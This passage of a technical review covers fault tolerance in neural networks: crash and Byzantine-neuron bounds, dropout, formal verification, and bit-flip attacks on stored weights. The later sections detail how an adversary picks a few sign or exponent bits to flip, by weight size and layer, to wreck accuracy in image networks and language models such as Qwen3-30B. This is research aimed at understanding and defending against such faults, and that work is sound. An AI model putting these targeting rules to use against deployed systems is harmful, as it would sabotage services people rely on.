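The network tolerates the failures if Fep is at most ε − ε′. With a single layer, Fep for crashes is f × w_out, which is the earlier bound.

Suppose a network has two layers of ten neurons, all the largest weights are 0.1, and one neuron crashes in each layer. The crash in the second layer changes the final output by up to 0.1. The crash in the first layer changes the input of each of the nine surviving second-layer neurons by up to 0.1. With K = 1/4, this changes their outputs by up to 0.025 each, and the final output by up to 9 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.0225. Fep is therefore 0.1225. With K = 1, the crash in the first layer changes the final output by up to 0.09, and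 Fep is 0.19.

The theorem covers a given number of crashes in each layer, not a total. To guarantee that the network survives any two crashes, a designer has to check every way of dividing them between the layers:

| Crashes in layer 1 | Crashes in layer 2 | Fep for K = 1/4 | Fep for K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1225 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With K = 1/4 and a margin of 0.15, one crash in each layer is safe, but two in the second layer may not be.

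Whether crashes do more damage in early or late layers depends on the factor by which the error can grow from one layer to the next, K × (Nⱼ − fⱼ) × wⱼ. In the example, this factor is 0.225 for K = 1/4 and 0.9 for K = 1, so the error shrinks on its way to the output, and the adversary does more damage by attacking the last layer. When the factor is above 1, the bound is larger for crashes in early layers.

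In deep networks, a factor above 1 can make the bound useless. With ten layers of ten neurons, K = 1/4 and all the largest weights equal to 1, the factor is 2.5, and Fep for one crash in the first layer is 2.5⁹, or about 3,800. But the output can't change by more than 10, because it is a sum over ten neurons whose values each change by less than 1.

The bound is also pessimistic because it uses the steepest slope everywhere. The sigmoid is steepest where its input is 0, and at an input of 4 the slope is about 14 times smaller. Piuri describes how neurons on the flat parts of the curve can mask errors. The small weights in the two-layer example can also keep the error below the bound. Each second-layer neuron receives ten values of at most 1, each multiplied by at most 0.1, so their sum is at most 1 unless the network adds a constant, as many do. For K = 1/4 the neuron then sends at most 0.73,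 and its crash changes the network's output by at most 0.073 instead of 0.1.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) acknowledged in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* that the worst-case bound can be too pessimistic for practical networks, and then considered average crashes.

The same reasoning applies when a single connection crashes, which is treated as setting its weight to 0. In the example with K = 1/4, losing one connection between the two layers changes one neuron's input by up to 0.1 and the final output by up to 0.0025. A first-layer neuron has ten such connections, so its crash can change the output by up to ten times as much if all the second-layer neurons are working.

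### Neurons that send wrong values

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui state the multilayer theorem for Byzantine neurons, which may send any value that the connections can carry. They assume that no connection can transmit a value with magnitude greater than C, because without a limit, a single Byzantine neuron in the last layer could shift the output arbitrarily far, and no network would tolerate even one.

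One step of their proof is wrong for these neurons. If a neuron should send y but sends y + λ, the output changes by the neuron's weight times λ. The proof instead uses the weight times y + λ and bounds it by the weight times C. But a sent value within the limit C can differ from the correct one by more than C.

For example, suppose C = 1 and a neuron with weight 0.1 sends −1 when it should send 0.9. The value is allowed, but it differs from the correct one by 1.9, so the output changes by 0.19. The theorem's bound on this change is 0.1, so with a margin of 0.15 it would wrongly imply that the network is safe.

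Replacing C with C + 1 corrects the bound for the sigmoid, because the correct value is always between 0 and 1. With C = 1, this doubles the results for the two-layer example, from 0.1225 to 0.245 and from 0.19 to 0.38. When C is large, the correction hardly matters. If the connections carry only positive values and C is at least 1, the difference can't exceed C, so no correction is necessary.

The crash results are unaffected. A crashed neuron counts as sending 0 instead of its correct value y, so the error is y, which is less than 1. Setting C to 1 therefore gives a valid bound for crashes. Taken literally, the expression in the proof would give a crash an error of zero, because the value sent is 0. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui avoid this by using the largest value a working neuron can send.

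### Rounding and slow neurons

The error margin also allows each neuron's output to be stored with fewer digits, which saves memory but makes every output slightly inaccurate. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui adapt the formula by replacing C with the rounding error and counting all the neurons in each layer as faulty.

In the example with two layers and K = 1/4, suppose rounding changes each output by at most λ. The second layer's errors change the final output by at most 10 × 0.1 × λ = λ, and the first layer's errors add at most λ/4. With a margin of 0.10, λ can be as large as 0.08. Three bits per neuron are enough, because they allow eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and rounding to the nearest one is off by at most 0.071.

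Another use is to avoid waiting for slow neurons. If the network tolerates f crashes in a layer, the next layer can start once all but f of the values have arrived. It counts the missing values as 0 and signals the slow neurons to drop their current computation. In the example with eight neurons, the formula allows the network to produce its output after six values arrive, but the sum of the largest weights shows that any four are enough.

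These uses all draw on the same margin, so a network that has already skipped four slow neurons in this example may have none left for a real crash.

### The cost of small weights and a low K

According to the formula, a designer can make a network more robust by reducing its largest weights or by choosing an activation function with a lower K. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui warn that either change can make the network larger or harder to train.

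If every weight is half as large, the network needs about twice as many neurons to produce the same output. Replacing every neuron with two copies, each with half the original's outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. In the two-layer example, this lowers Fep for one crash per layer from 0.1225 to 0.0619.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui argue that a network with large enough layers can tolerate any given set of failures, even if its margin is tiny. In their short proof, they add neurons until the condition holds, but they don't mention that the weights must shrink. If the weights stay the same, larger layers usually increase Fep because more neurons pass the error on. Copying fills this gap because it reduces the weights as it adds neurons.

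Copying neurons helps against an adversary that can crash a fixed number of them, but not against one that can crash a fixed share. Duplicating all eight neurons in the earlier example raises the number of crashes the network tolerates from four of eight to eight of sixteen, so the share stays at half. Piuri objected that making each neuron's contribution small enough takes so many neurons that building the network in hardware becomes infeasible. Larger networks also tend to need more training data to avoid fitting the examples too closely and doing badly on new inputs.

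A neuron with a low K responds more gradually, so it distinguishes similar inputs less well. To raise a sigmoid's output from 0.1 to 0.9, the input has to rise by about 1.1 when K = 1 and by about 4.4 when K = 1/4. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui expect networks with a low K to need more neurons and longer training.

Training can also undo the benefit of a lower K. Halving a sigmoid neuron's slope doesn't change its behavior if its incoming weights, and any constant added to its sum, are doubled. If training doubles them, the network computes the same function and Fep doesn't change, because each K in the formula is multiplied by one of those weights. A low K therefore helps only if something also keeps the weights small. Mehrotra and colleagues added a penalty for large weights to the training objective, but by itself it improved robustness only slightly, much less than deleting and copying neurons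 did.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui suggested training networks to reduce Fep directly. They knew of only one earlier attempt to include crashes in the training objective, by Neti and colleagues, and it covered the loss of a single neuron. They left open how much computation training a network to tolerate a given number of crashes would take.

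## Average crashes against worst crashes, 2017 to the present

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound assumes that every crashed neuron has the largest weight and was sending its highest possible value. Few real failures are that severe, so a designer who relies on the bound may reject a network that would have worked for years. Later in 2017, El Mhamdi and colleagues responded to this objection by asking how much error crashes cause on average.

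Testing alone can't answer the question. Their example is a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them to radiation over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to lose 50 neurons, and an engineer would have to test each on every possible input.

### From the largest weight to the mean weight

For a network with one layer, El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the largest weight with the mean weight, w_av, ignoring signs. If f neurons crash at random, each costs at most C × w_av on average, where C is the largest value a neuron can send. The average error therefore stays within the limit ε if

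f ≤ (ε − ε′) / (C × w_av).

The eight neurons in the earlier example have a mean weight of 0.0175, so a margin of 0.10 allows five crashes on average, compared with four in the worst case. Under the average guarantee, some sets of five crashes can still exceed the margin.

For networks with several layers, El Mhamdi and colleagues replace each layer's largest weight in the 2017 formula with that layer's mean weight. This can underestimate the damage, because a neuron with large incoming weights may also have large outgoing ones, so the formula gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. Suppose the second layer has two neurons. One has a weight of 1 on all its incoming and outgoing connections, and the other has only weights of 0, so the mean is 0.5 in both layers of weights. The neurons use the ReLU, an activation function that turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.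 If a first-layer neuron that always sends 1 crashes, the output drops by 1, but the formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

### Averaging over inputs or over crashes

"Average" can refer to the inputs, to the sets of crashed neurons, or to both. El Mhamdi and colleagues measure the error for a given number of crashes in three ways:

- Ω_av is the average over all sets of crashed neurons and all inputs.
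- Ω_mav takes the worst set for each input and averages the resulting errors over the inputs.
- Ω_max is the error for the worst set on the worst input.

Suppose one of three neurons crashes, and there are only two inputs:

| | A crashes | B crashes | C crashes | Worst crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on input 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Error on input 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Here Ω_av is 0.25, Ω_mav is 0.6 and Ω_max is 0.9. Ω_mav describes an adversary that sees each input before choosing which neuron to crash. An adversary that had to choose one neuron for both inputs would crash A and cause an average error of 0.45.

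El Mhamdi and colleagues computed these measures on random networks with four layers of four neurons. In the ReLU networks, Ω_max was on average about a hundred times as large as Ω_mav. Both measures use the worst set of crashes, so this ratio compares the worst input with the average input, not chosen crashes with random ones. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so a few extreme inputs can make Ω_max very large. With the sigmoid, whose output can't exceed 1, the two measures were close.

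### Two months for five crashes

They also trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. One network had a single layer of 48 neurons. Testing every set of up to five crashes on 60,000 images took about 10¹¹ runs and two months on one computer. They estimated that 100 processor cores could test all sets of six in about four days, but that sets of eight would take more than four months. The measured average error stayed below the limit calculated from the mean weight.

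Testing the neurons one at a time is much faster but can miss the worst combinations. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing some pairs of units from an MNIST network did more damage than the two single removals combined.

### Training with random crashes

Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step so that the network learns not to depend on any particular one. Engineers mostly use it to improve accuracy on new inputs. El Mhamdi and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to test whether it also helps against crashes.

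The error measured here was Ω_mav, which uses the worst set of crashes for each image. Of the four networks, only the one trained without dropout couldn't tolerate three crashes when the average error was limited to 0.15. With a limit of 0.03, only the networks with dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.3 could tolerate even one crash. In these small networks, dropout therefore helped against a few chosen crashes as well as random ones.

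That protection may not extend far beyond the dropout rate used in training. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, argue that a network can withstand dropout by copying the same information into several neurons. Training rewards only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. In their MNIST networks, accuracy on the training images hardly fell until the share of removed neurons reached the dropout rate. Beyond that, networks that had memorized random labels deteriorated quickly, while those trained on correct labels held up much better. Morcos and colleagues removed neurons in random order, so they didn't test an adversary.

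Suppose only three of a network's 1,000 neurons hold copies of some vital information. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 switches off about 100 neurons per step, but it hits all three copies only once in 1,000 steps on average. Dropout therefore does little to encourage a fourth copy, and an adversary could remove the information by crashing just those three neurons.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) showed that removing chosen filters can do much more damage than removing random ones. They studied Inception-v3, an image-recognition network with 17,216 filters, each detecting one pattern across the whole image. They scored every filter by its average contribution to accuracy when various others were missing. Removing the ten filters with the highest scores cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Removed filters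 kept sending their average output instead of 0, so this was not quite a crash. The scores rank filters individually, so some other set of 20 might do even more damage.

### Training against chosen crashes

The obvious remedy is to let an adversary choose which neurons to switch off during training. Park, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, do this in four steps:

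1. Draw a random selection of neurons to switch off, as in ordinary dropout.
2. Estimate for each neuron how much switching it on or off would change the error. This takes a single backward pass through the network.
3. Change the selection where this raises the error most, until it differs from the random one by a set amount.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error under both the random selection and the altered one.

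The limit in step 3 is necessary because an unrestricted adversary could switch off a whole layer, leaving nothing to train. Step 2 considers each neuron separately, so the method can miss neurons that back each other up.

Adversarial dropout lowered the error rate on MNIST from 0.53% with ordinary dropout to 0.46%. A variant combined with training on adversarially altered images reached an error rate of 9.22%, the best at the time, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with labels for only 4,000 of them. Park and colleagues were trying to improve accuracy on new images. They measured it with all neurons working and didn't test whether the trained networks could survive chosen crashes.

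*Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) applies adversarial dropout to networks that process sequences. The adversary updates its selection several times to get closer to the worst one, but can change at most 3% of the selection. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes another version that switches off whole channels of an image network instead of single values.

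*Excitation Dropout* (Zunino, Bargal and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing the protection itself. The method switches off neurons more often if they contribute more to the correct answer. With ten neurons and a base rate of one half, a neuron that supplies 30% of the evidence is off 79% of the time, and one that supplies 2% is off 16% of the time. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy rose to 35.8%, against 28.9% for the next best kind of dropout. The trained networks also stayed more accurate when Zunino and colleagues removed the most relevant neurons, the least relevant or a random selection. This is direct evidence of protection against targeted removal, although an adversary that searched for the worst set might do more damage than one that follows a relevance ranking.

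Other kinds of robustness don't automatically bring this protection. *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* (2019) prepares networks for pruning, which removes their least important parts rather than the most important ones an adversary would remove. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) tested networks trained to resist adversarially altered inputs. As more weights got stuck at zero, these networks began to lose accuracy earlier than normally trained ones, and the difference became clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty.

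### Random crashes in wide networks

The average error can be low even when rare crashes cause large errors, so El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) sought a probabilistic guarantee in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*. In their model, each neuron crashes independently with probability p. A network is (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that crashes add ε or more to its error is at most δ.

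El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that even estimating the average error to within a constant factor is NP-hard in general, so they restrict the problem to crash probabilities of at most about one in a thousand and layers of at least about a hundred neurons. Their main assumption, the "continuous limit", is that neighbouring neurons in a layer compute similar functions. A wider network is then a finer-grained version of a narrower one, like a photograph of the same scene with more pixels. With n neurons in a layer, each contributes only about 1/n of the output. Duplicating neurons produces this structure, and the researchers also encourage it by penalizing differences between neighbours' weights during training.

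Two networks with the same average loss can differ in how much the loss varies from one run to another. For example, suppose two networks each have n neurons that all send 1. The first outputs the average of all n values, and the second outputs only the first neuron's value. Random crashes remove an average share p of the output in both, but the variance of the loss is about p/n in the first network and p in the second.

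Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, turns these numbers into a guarantee:

δ = variance / (ε − average loss)².

With p = 0.001, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the first network gets δ ≈ 1.2%, which is very cautious, since the chance that ten or more of its neurons crash is about one in ten million. The second network loses its whole output with probability 0.1%. An engineer who expects only random crashes might accept either network, but an adversary who can crash a single neuron removes 0.1% of the first network's output and all of the second's.

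For deeper networks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each neuron and add up the effects. The calculation takes about as long as running the network once. Bounds that multiply together a factor for each layer, such as the 2017 worst-case bound, grow exponentially with depth because the factor is rarely below 1 in practice. The new method avoids this growth by using the network's actual sensitivity instead of each layer's greatest possible sensitivity, but it assumes that the actual sensitivities stay bounded as the network gets wider. The approximation also requires a smooth activation function, so the proof doesn't cover ReLU.

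In one experiment, MNIST networks were trained with ten dropout rates between 0 and 6%, and 5% of the first layer was crashed at random. The new variance estimate put 3.6% of the pairs of networks in the wrong order of dropout rate, compared with 25% to 32% for estimates that multiply a factor per layer. The new method also correctly predicted the size of the error in VGG16, a much larger image-recognition network.

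A designer can make failure even rarer by running several copies of the network and taking the median of their outputs, which is wrong only if about half the copies are wrong. El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that each added copy cuts the probability of failure by a factor of e, about 2.7, if a single copy fails less than a third of the time. This is too optimistic when a single copy fails almost a third of the time. If each copy fails independently with probability 1/3, the median of 21 copies can still fail 5.6% of the time, and it takes about 200 copies to reduce this to one in two million.

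The continuous limit would also protect against an adversary, because each neuron would contribute only about 1/n and even the worst few crashes would do little damage. But at least some ordinary trained networks are far from this limit. In Inception-v3, removing 20 of the 17,216 filters destroyed most of the accuracy.

### Radiation, ageing chips and attackers

Radiation strikes roughly at random, so an average or a probability is usually a more useful guide than the worst case. For permanent damage, though, the average describes a large fleet of chips, so a limit on the probability of a large error is more informative for an operator with only one satellite. The 2019 guarantee doesn't cover the satellite example, because losing 50 of 150 neurons means a crash probability of one third instead of one in a thousand. It suits chips that engineers can replace before many neurons have failed.

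As a chip ages, its failures accumulate, and neurons that share a circuit or a power line may fail together. The probabilistic guarantee assumes independent crashes, so the worst-case bound is the safer choice when crashes may be linked or when an attacker causes them.

The crash model may be too mild. *A Study of Deep Learning Robustness Against Computation Failures* (2017) calls it the optimistic case because it assumes that the hardware detects a faulty output and replaces it with 0. In the paper's pessimistic model, a faulty circuit outputs a random value from its whole range. An undetected radiation fault may behave more like this second model, which would make it closer to a Byzantine failure than to a crash.

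### Proofs for every input

Even exhaustive crash tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network for every input in some region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses one to compare a network with a copy in which some components always send a constant, such as 0. The verifier checks that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than a set amount when given the same input. If the constant is 0 and the check succeeds, crashing those particular components can't change the output by more than that amount for any input in the region.

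One of their examples shows that two crashes can do less harm than one. A toy network combines 0/1 values by exclusive or, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Three of its components send x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing one copy makes the result wrong, but removing the other as well corrects it. Guaranteeing tolerance of up to five crashes therefore requires checking smaller sets as well as every set of five.

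Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove that ablating certain neurons removes one skill from a network and preserves another. They also prove that no fixed procedure that observes only a finite number of outputs can certify that an ablation has removed a skill. In a network they constructed, the skill appeared to be gone at all 40,401 points of a test grid, but the verifier found a band of inputs 0.0006 wide where it survived. The same thing happened in three of 160 networks that they trained in the ordinary way.

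Exact proofs work only for tiny networks. Uddin and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with eight numbers representing each token (a word or symbol). A proof covering all six-token sequences, with small disturbances to the numbers, took 230 seconds. With twelve numbers per token, the verifier exceeded its 300-second limit. A faster method that calculates upper and lower bounds on the output handled a transformer with 64 numbers per token. Its proofs are always correct, but it can fail to prove some true statements.

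Each of these proofs also covers only one set of ablated components. The MNIST network with 48 neurons has 1.9 million sets of up to five neurons. At 230 seconds per proof, covering them all would take 14 years. A verifier could instead treat each neuron's crash as an extra yes/no choice and search for the worst set and the worst input together, but neither Hadad and colleagues nor Uddin and colleagues tried this.

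Faults that change weights slightly are harder to verify than faults that remove neurons. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers networks in which every stored weight may be off by a small amount, as in analog chips. The verifier must then multiply unknown weights by unknown neuron outputs, while current exact tools rely on one of the two being fixed. Wurm proves that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers, which most researchers believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. This remains true even if the permitted errors are very small and the activation function is the identity. Wurm notes that in practice engineers protect stored weights with redundancy and error-correcting codes instead of proofs.

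## Trained networks that fail after a few bit flips, 2019 to the present

Wurm studied faults that shift every weight slightly. In digital memory, a fault can instead change a single bit of one weight and leave the others intact. Radiation and ageing chips cause such flips by accident, and an attacker who shares a machine with the network can sometimes cause them on purpose.

### What a flipped bit does to a weight

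Computers usually store a weight in a binary form of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent e and 23 for the digits m, called the mantissa:

weight = ± 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/2²³).

A weight of 0.5 has e = 126 and m = 0. Flipping the last mantissa bit turns it into 0.50000006, and flipping the sign bit turns it into −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e, which turns the weight into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A 16-bit format has a smaller range, but Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) calculate in *SBFA* that the same flip still turns 0.5 into 32,768.

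Suppose a neuron sends 0.8 over a connection whose weight, 0.5, is stored in 16 bits. The connection adds 0.4 to the next neuron's sum.

| Fault | Contribution to the sum | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0 |
| The neuron crashes | 0 | 0.4 |
| The weight's sign bit flips | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| The weight's top exponent bit flips | about 26,214 | about 26,214 |

A crash removes w·y from the sum, where w is the weight and y is the value sent. A sign flip changes the sum by 2w·y, and an exponent flip can change it by far more.

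A flip is therefore a stronger failure than a crash. The connection keeps sending but sends a wrong value, as in a Byzantine failure, so a guarantee against crashes doesn't cover it. The earlier network of eight neurons, with a margin of 0.10, tolerates any four crashes but only one sign flip in its output weights. Reversing the largest weight, 0.04, can move the output by 0.08, which is within the margin, but reversing the two largest can move it by 0.14. The network can't tolerate one flip of a top exponent bit.

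A bit flip affects only one connection, while a crashed neuron stops sending signals on all of its connections. But many image networks apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, so one wrong weight distorts the filter's output across the whole image.

### Half the weights in most networks

By 2019, many researchers believed that trained networks tolerate damaged weights well. Hong (2020), in *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, points out that the supporting studies had measured only the best case, by removing the weights that mattered least, or the average case, by averaging the effect of many random errors.

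In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) looked for the worst case by flipping one bit at a time in 19 image-recognition networks. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10%. In 18 of the networks, 40% to 51% of the weights were vulnerable, and in the other, 99% were. Every network had at least one bit that, when flipped, reduced accuracy by more than 90%.

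Almost all the damage came from exponent bits, especially the top one. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) reports the same pattern in two small networks, where the top exponent bit accounted for 93% and 91% of the harmful flips.

The share is close to half because most of the networks used ReLU, which makes the effect of a flip depend on the weight's sign. If a positive weight becomes enormous, the next neuron outputs an enormous value that drowns out everything else. When a negative weight becomes enormous, the neuron's sum becomes hugely negative and ReLU turns it into 0, which is the same as a crash, and these networks usually survived it. The network with 99% vulnerable weights used a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through.

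The damage also depends on whether a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Nearly all weights are smaller than 2 in absolute value, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes them vastly larger. For weights of absolute value 2 or more, the bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks them almost to zero. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues counted the two directions separately, no flip from 1 to 0 did severe harm.

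Widening a network and using dropout can help against crashes, but they did little against bit flips. Doubling the width left the share of vulnerable weights unchanged, and dropout lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points. Neither measure limits how large a single weight can become.

An adversary gains more from choosing the right bit than from choosing the right weight. In VGG16, 42% of the sampled weights were vulnerable to a flip of their top exponent bit. That bit is only one of the 32 in each weight, so a random flip does severe harm about 1.3% of the time. Fifty random flips would have roughly an even chance of including a harmful one.

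Hong and colleagues found that flipping a weight's sign bit did no severe harm in the networks where they tried it. They attributed this to most weights lying between −1 and 1, since reversing the sign of such a weight changes it by at most 2.

### Two sign flips in ResNet-50

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv reached a very different conclusion about sign bits in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025, revised 2026). They tested 48 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

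Random sign flips usually did little damage. Many of the networks kept most of their accuracy after 100,000 flips, about 0.4% of the weights in a network the size of ResNet-50. However, at least sixteen lost half their accuracy or more.

Chosen flips did far more damage. The basic rule ranks the weights by absolute value and flips the signs of the largest. It considers only the first ten layers and takes at most one weight from each filter. The adversary needs no data and doesn't have to run the network. A refined version runs the network once on random input and works backwards from the output to estimate how strongly each weight affects it. It then adds this estimate to the weight's absolute value.

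With the refined version, two sign flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%, from 80.4% to about 0.2%, which is close to random guessing. A single flip did almost as much damage. Choosing flips by size alone was much less effective on this network, with two flips removing only 6.6% of its accuracy. The paper's tables give inconsistent losses for ten flips chosen by size, 52% in one and 99.7% in another.

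Neither version finds the worst flips in every network. Ten flips chosen by size removed 91% of EfficientNetV2-S's accuracy, while ten chosen by the refined version removed only 13%. Under either version, 42 of the 48 networks lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten flips. EfficientNet-B7 lost only about a quarter.

The basic rule has a rough mathematical justification. At the end of training, the network's error is near a minimum, so changing one weight by a small amount d raises the error by about ½Hd², where H measures how sharply the error curves upward as that weight changes. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by w and raises the error by about ½Hw². Reversing its sign changes it by 2w and raises the error by about 2Hw², four times as much. Yann LeCun and colleagues used the same approximation around 1990 to find weights that a designer could safely remove.

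If H is about the same for all the weights in a layer, the largest weight is the most damaging one to reverse. But H can differ greatly between layers, so comparing weight sizes across the whole network can mislead. The approximation is also unreliable for reversing a large weight, because it holds only for small changes.

### Why two flips in one filter can cancel

A filter multiplies the brightness of each point in a small patch of the image by a weight and adds the results. A standard filter for detecting horizontal edges has the weights 1, 2, 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle row and −1, −2, −1 in the bottom row. On a patch of even brightness, the top and bottom rows cancel, so the output is 0. At a horizontal edge, one of these rows is brighter than the other, so the output is large.

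Suppose every point in the patch has brightness 1 and the 2 in the top row becomes −2. The output changes from 0 to −4, so the filter falsely detects an edge in every blank area. If a second flip then changes the −2 in the bottom row to 2, the output returns to 0 and the false edges disappear, although the filter still differs from the original.

For flips of the weights wᵢ and wⱼ, the output changes by

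Δy = −2(wᵢxᵢ + wⱼxⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the brightness values at those two points. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and edge filters have large weights of opposite sign, so the two terms often partly cancel.

Galil and colleagues found that an extra bit flip can partly reverse the damage if it is in a filter that already has one. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips cut accuracy by 81%. Adding a third in a filter that already had one reduced the drop to 47%, while adding it in a different filter increased the drop to 94%. In RegNet-Y 16GF, a larger network, six flips cut accuracy by 74%, and a seventh in an already damaged filter reduced the drop to about 67%.

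An adversary that picks the highest-ranked weights can waste part of its budget, or even undo some of the damage, because changes to weights in the same filter can cancel out. Choosing at most one weight per filter prevents this, but weights in different filters may still interact.

### The same rule in different layers

Galil and colleagues tested the choice of layer in ShuffleNetV2, a small image network whose largest weights are in its later layers. The table gives the percentage of accuracy lost when the rule picks the largest weights from different parts of the network:

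| Layers considered | 1 flip | 2 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| First 10 | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| First 2 | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| First only | 59.5 | 53.7 | 88.5 |
| Last 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Reversing the sign of the largest weight in this network lowers accuracy by only 0.13%. Reversing a smaller weight, the largest in the first ten layers, lowers it by 93.9%.

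Early layers of image networks detect simple features, such as edges, that all the later layers rely on. An error in an early layer also passes through more layers and may grow on the way, as in the 2017 bound when the factor per layer is above 1. Galil and colleagues rely mainly on experiments. They offer a similar argument only as motivation, because an upper bound on how much an error can grow doesn't prove that it will.

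### Why the two studies disagree about sign bits

In 2019, Hong and colleagues tested sign bits only in small networks, so Galil and colleagues are only partly right that the study excluded them. Hong and colleagues flipped every bit of every weight in eight networks for recognizing handwritten digits, the largest of which had about 86,000 weights. A full test of VGG16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken 942 days, so they flipped only exponent bits in six medium-sized networks and only the top exponent bit in the five ImageNet networks. They therefore did not check whether their result for sign bits carried over to large networks.

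The number of flips explains part of the difference, since Hong and colleagues made one flip at a time and Galil and colleagues made up to ten. But in more than half of the 48 ImageNet networks, flipping the sign of a single parameter chosen by its magnitude removed over 10% of the accuracy, enough to count as severe in the 2019 study. In the smallest vision transformer, one such flip removed 99.7% of the accuracy.

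Hong and colleagues tried every weight in the small networks, so the choice of weight can't explain the result there, though it matters in a large network. For the ImageNet networks, they drew samples of 20,000 weights. A sample of that size was enough for exponent bits, because nearly half the weights were vulnerable. It would probably have missed the few critical sign bits, because it covered only 0.08% of ResNet-50's weights.

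The type of network is therefore probably the main reason for the disagreement. The argument that a sign flip changes a weight by at most 2 is correct. That change is tiny compared with the change from an exponent flip, but it can still reverse a feature that the rest of a deep network depends on.

Even in image networks, sign flips did more damage than exponent flips in only six of the 11 networks where Galil and colleagues compared ten flips of each kind. One likely reason sign flips could do more damage is that the rule for choosing weights picks the largest ones. Flipping the top exponent bit can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸, but it shrinks a weight of 2 or more almost to zero, which does less harm than reversing its sign.

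### Language models

Galil and colleagues applied the same approach to three language models, using 50 mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B normally solved 39 of them (78%). After two sign flips chosen by size from its first five blocks (groups of layers), it solved none and kept repeating the same sentence. After 27 random sign flips in those blocks, it still solved 35 (70%).

Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The two flips were in two different experts. A related test with one exponent flip suggests how damage to a single expert can spread. The model used the damaged expert for only 4% of the tokens, but its answer was gibberish from the start. The expert had helped to process the question, and the model uses its representation of the question whenever it writes a new token.

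The other two models needed more sign flips. Nemotron Nano, with 8 billion weights, failed completely after 32 flips chosen by size from its first five blocks. Qwen3-4B lost only 2.3% of its accuracy after 30 such flips, but all of it after 14 when the rule could choose from every layer, so targeting early layers doesn't always help the adversary. A single exponent flip chosen by size reduced each of the three models to 0% accuracy, and one random exponent flip left Qwen3-30B with 6%.

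In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested the size rule on three other models, storing the affected weights as 8-bit whole numbers. In each model they flipped the 64 highest-ranked bits one at a time. None of the flips seriously harmed Llama-2-7B or Gemma-2-2B, and only one seriously harmed Mistral-7B. By contrast, when a method that searches for sensitive bits using real text chose 64 bits in Mistral-7B, 62 of the flips each cut accuracy by at least half. The same method found no harmful bits in Gemma-2-2B, but another search found a few.

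The number format probably explains part of the size rule's failure. In this 8-bit format, flipping the sign bit moves a number by 128 steps rather than negating it, so the largest possible value, 127, becomes −1, which is nearly zero. Flipping the sign bit of one of the largest weights therefore nearly removes it, and most of these removals did little harm. The test also used one flip, while the collapse of Qwen3-30B took two.

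A better search can find a fatal flip in models that seem robust. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models tolerated sign flips fairly well. They searched all the bits for a flip that would raise the error sharply while keeping the weight within the normal range for its layer. In each of seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models stored in 16 bits, one flip reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test to zero. Each model had between 8 and 53 bits where a single flip pushed accuracy below random guessing. A check for abnormally large weights wouldn't detect any of these flips.

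### Limiting how far a value can move

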